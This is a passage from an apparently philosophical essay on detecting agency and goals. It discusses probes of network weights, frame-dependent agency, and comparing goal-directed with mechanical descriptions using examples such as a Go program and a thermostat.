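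Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify goals from a network's raw weights, the numbers it learns in training. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learnt. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment does suggest that one goal can have many internal forms. But if the tasks call for different answers, running the networks on a few examples would be enough to distinguish them, so the weights must contain information that the probes failed to extract.

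### Relative or arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer always has to make four choices before deciding whether something is an agent: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. An observer could treat a blind person's stick as part of the person or part of the environment. An observer could even say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has that as its goal. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, while Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

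Both go too far, because the verdict depends on which models an observer compares, but once the observer has fixed the models and their priors, the behaviour determines the result. Allowing agents to switch goals reversed the verdict on the path that changed direction, but anyone who compares the same three models on that path will rank the goal-switching agent first, the device second and the agent with a fixed goal last. An observer who leaves out the goal-switching agent misses a better explanation, just as an archaeologist who doesn't know about nut-cracking monkeys would.

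Which description is better can also change as evidence accumulates, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a full mechanical description of a Go program takes 100 million bits and predicts every move exactly. "It wants to win" takes 100 bits but leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about each move. Counting both the description and the remaining uncertainty, the goal gives the shorter total until the observer has seen about 50 million moves, and the mechanical description gives the shorter total after that. The program is still as much an agent as before. McGregor and colleagues stress that the two descriptions are different kinds of explanation for the same behaviour and need not compete. The 87% for the triangle in the corridor is therefore best understood as the probability that the agent description is better, since the triangle could be a mechanism in either case.

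The comparison becomes arbitrary if the observer chooses the models to get a particular answer. An observer who allows every imaginable goal but only the crudest devices will find agents everywhere, while the reverse choice would rule them out. The usual safeguard in model comparison is to fix both sets of models in advance, include the best mechanical rule anyone can think of, and score the models on behaviour that nobody used to build them. If several reasonable choices of models lead to the same conclusion, the choice among them hardly matters. If they lead to different conclusions, as they may for a thermostat, the observer can report how well each model performs without classifying the thermostat as an agent or a device.
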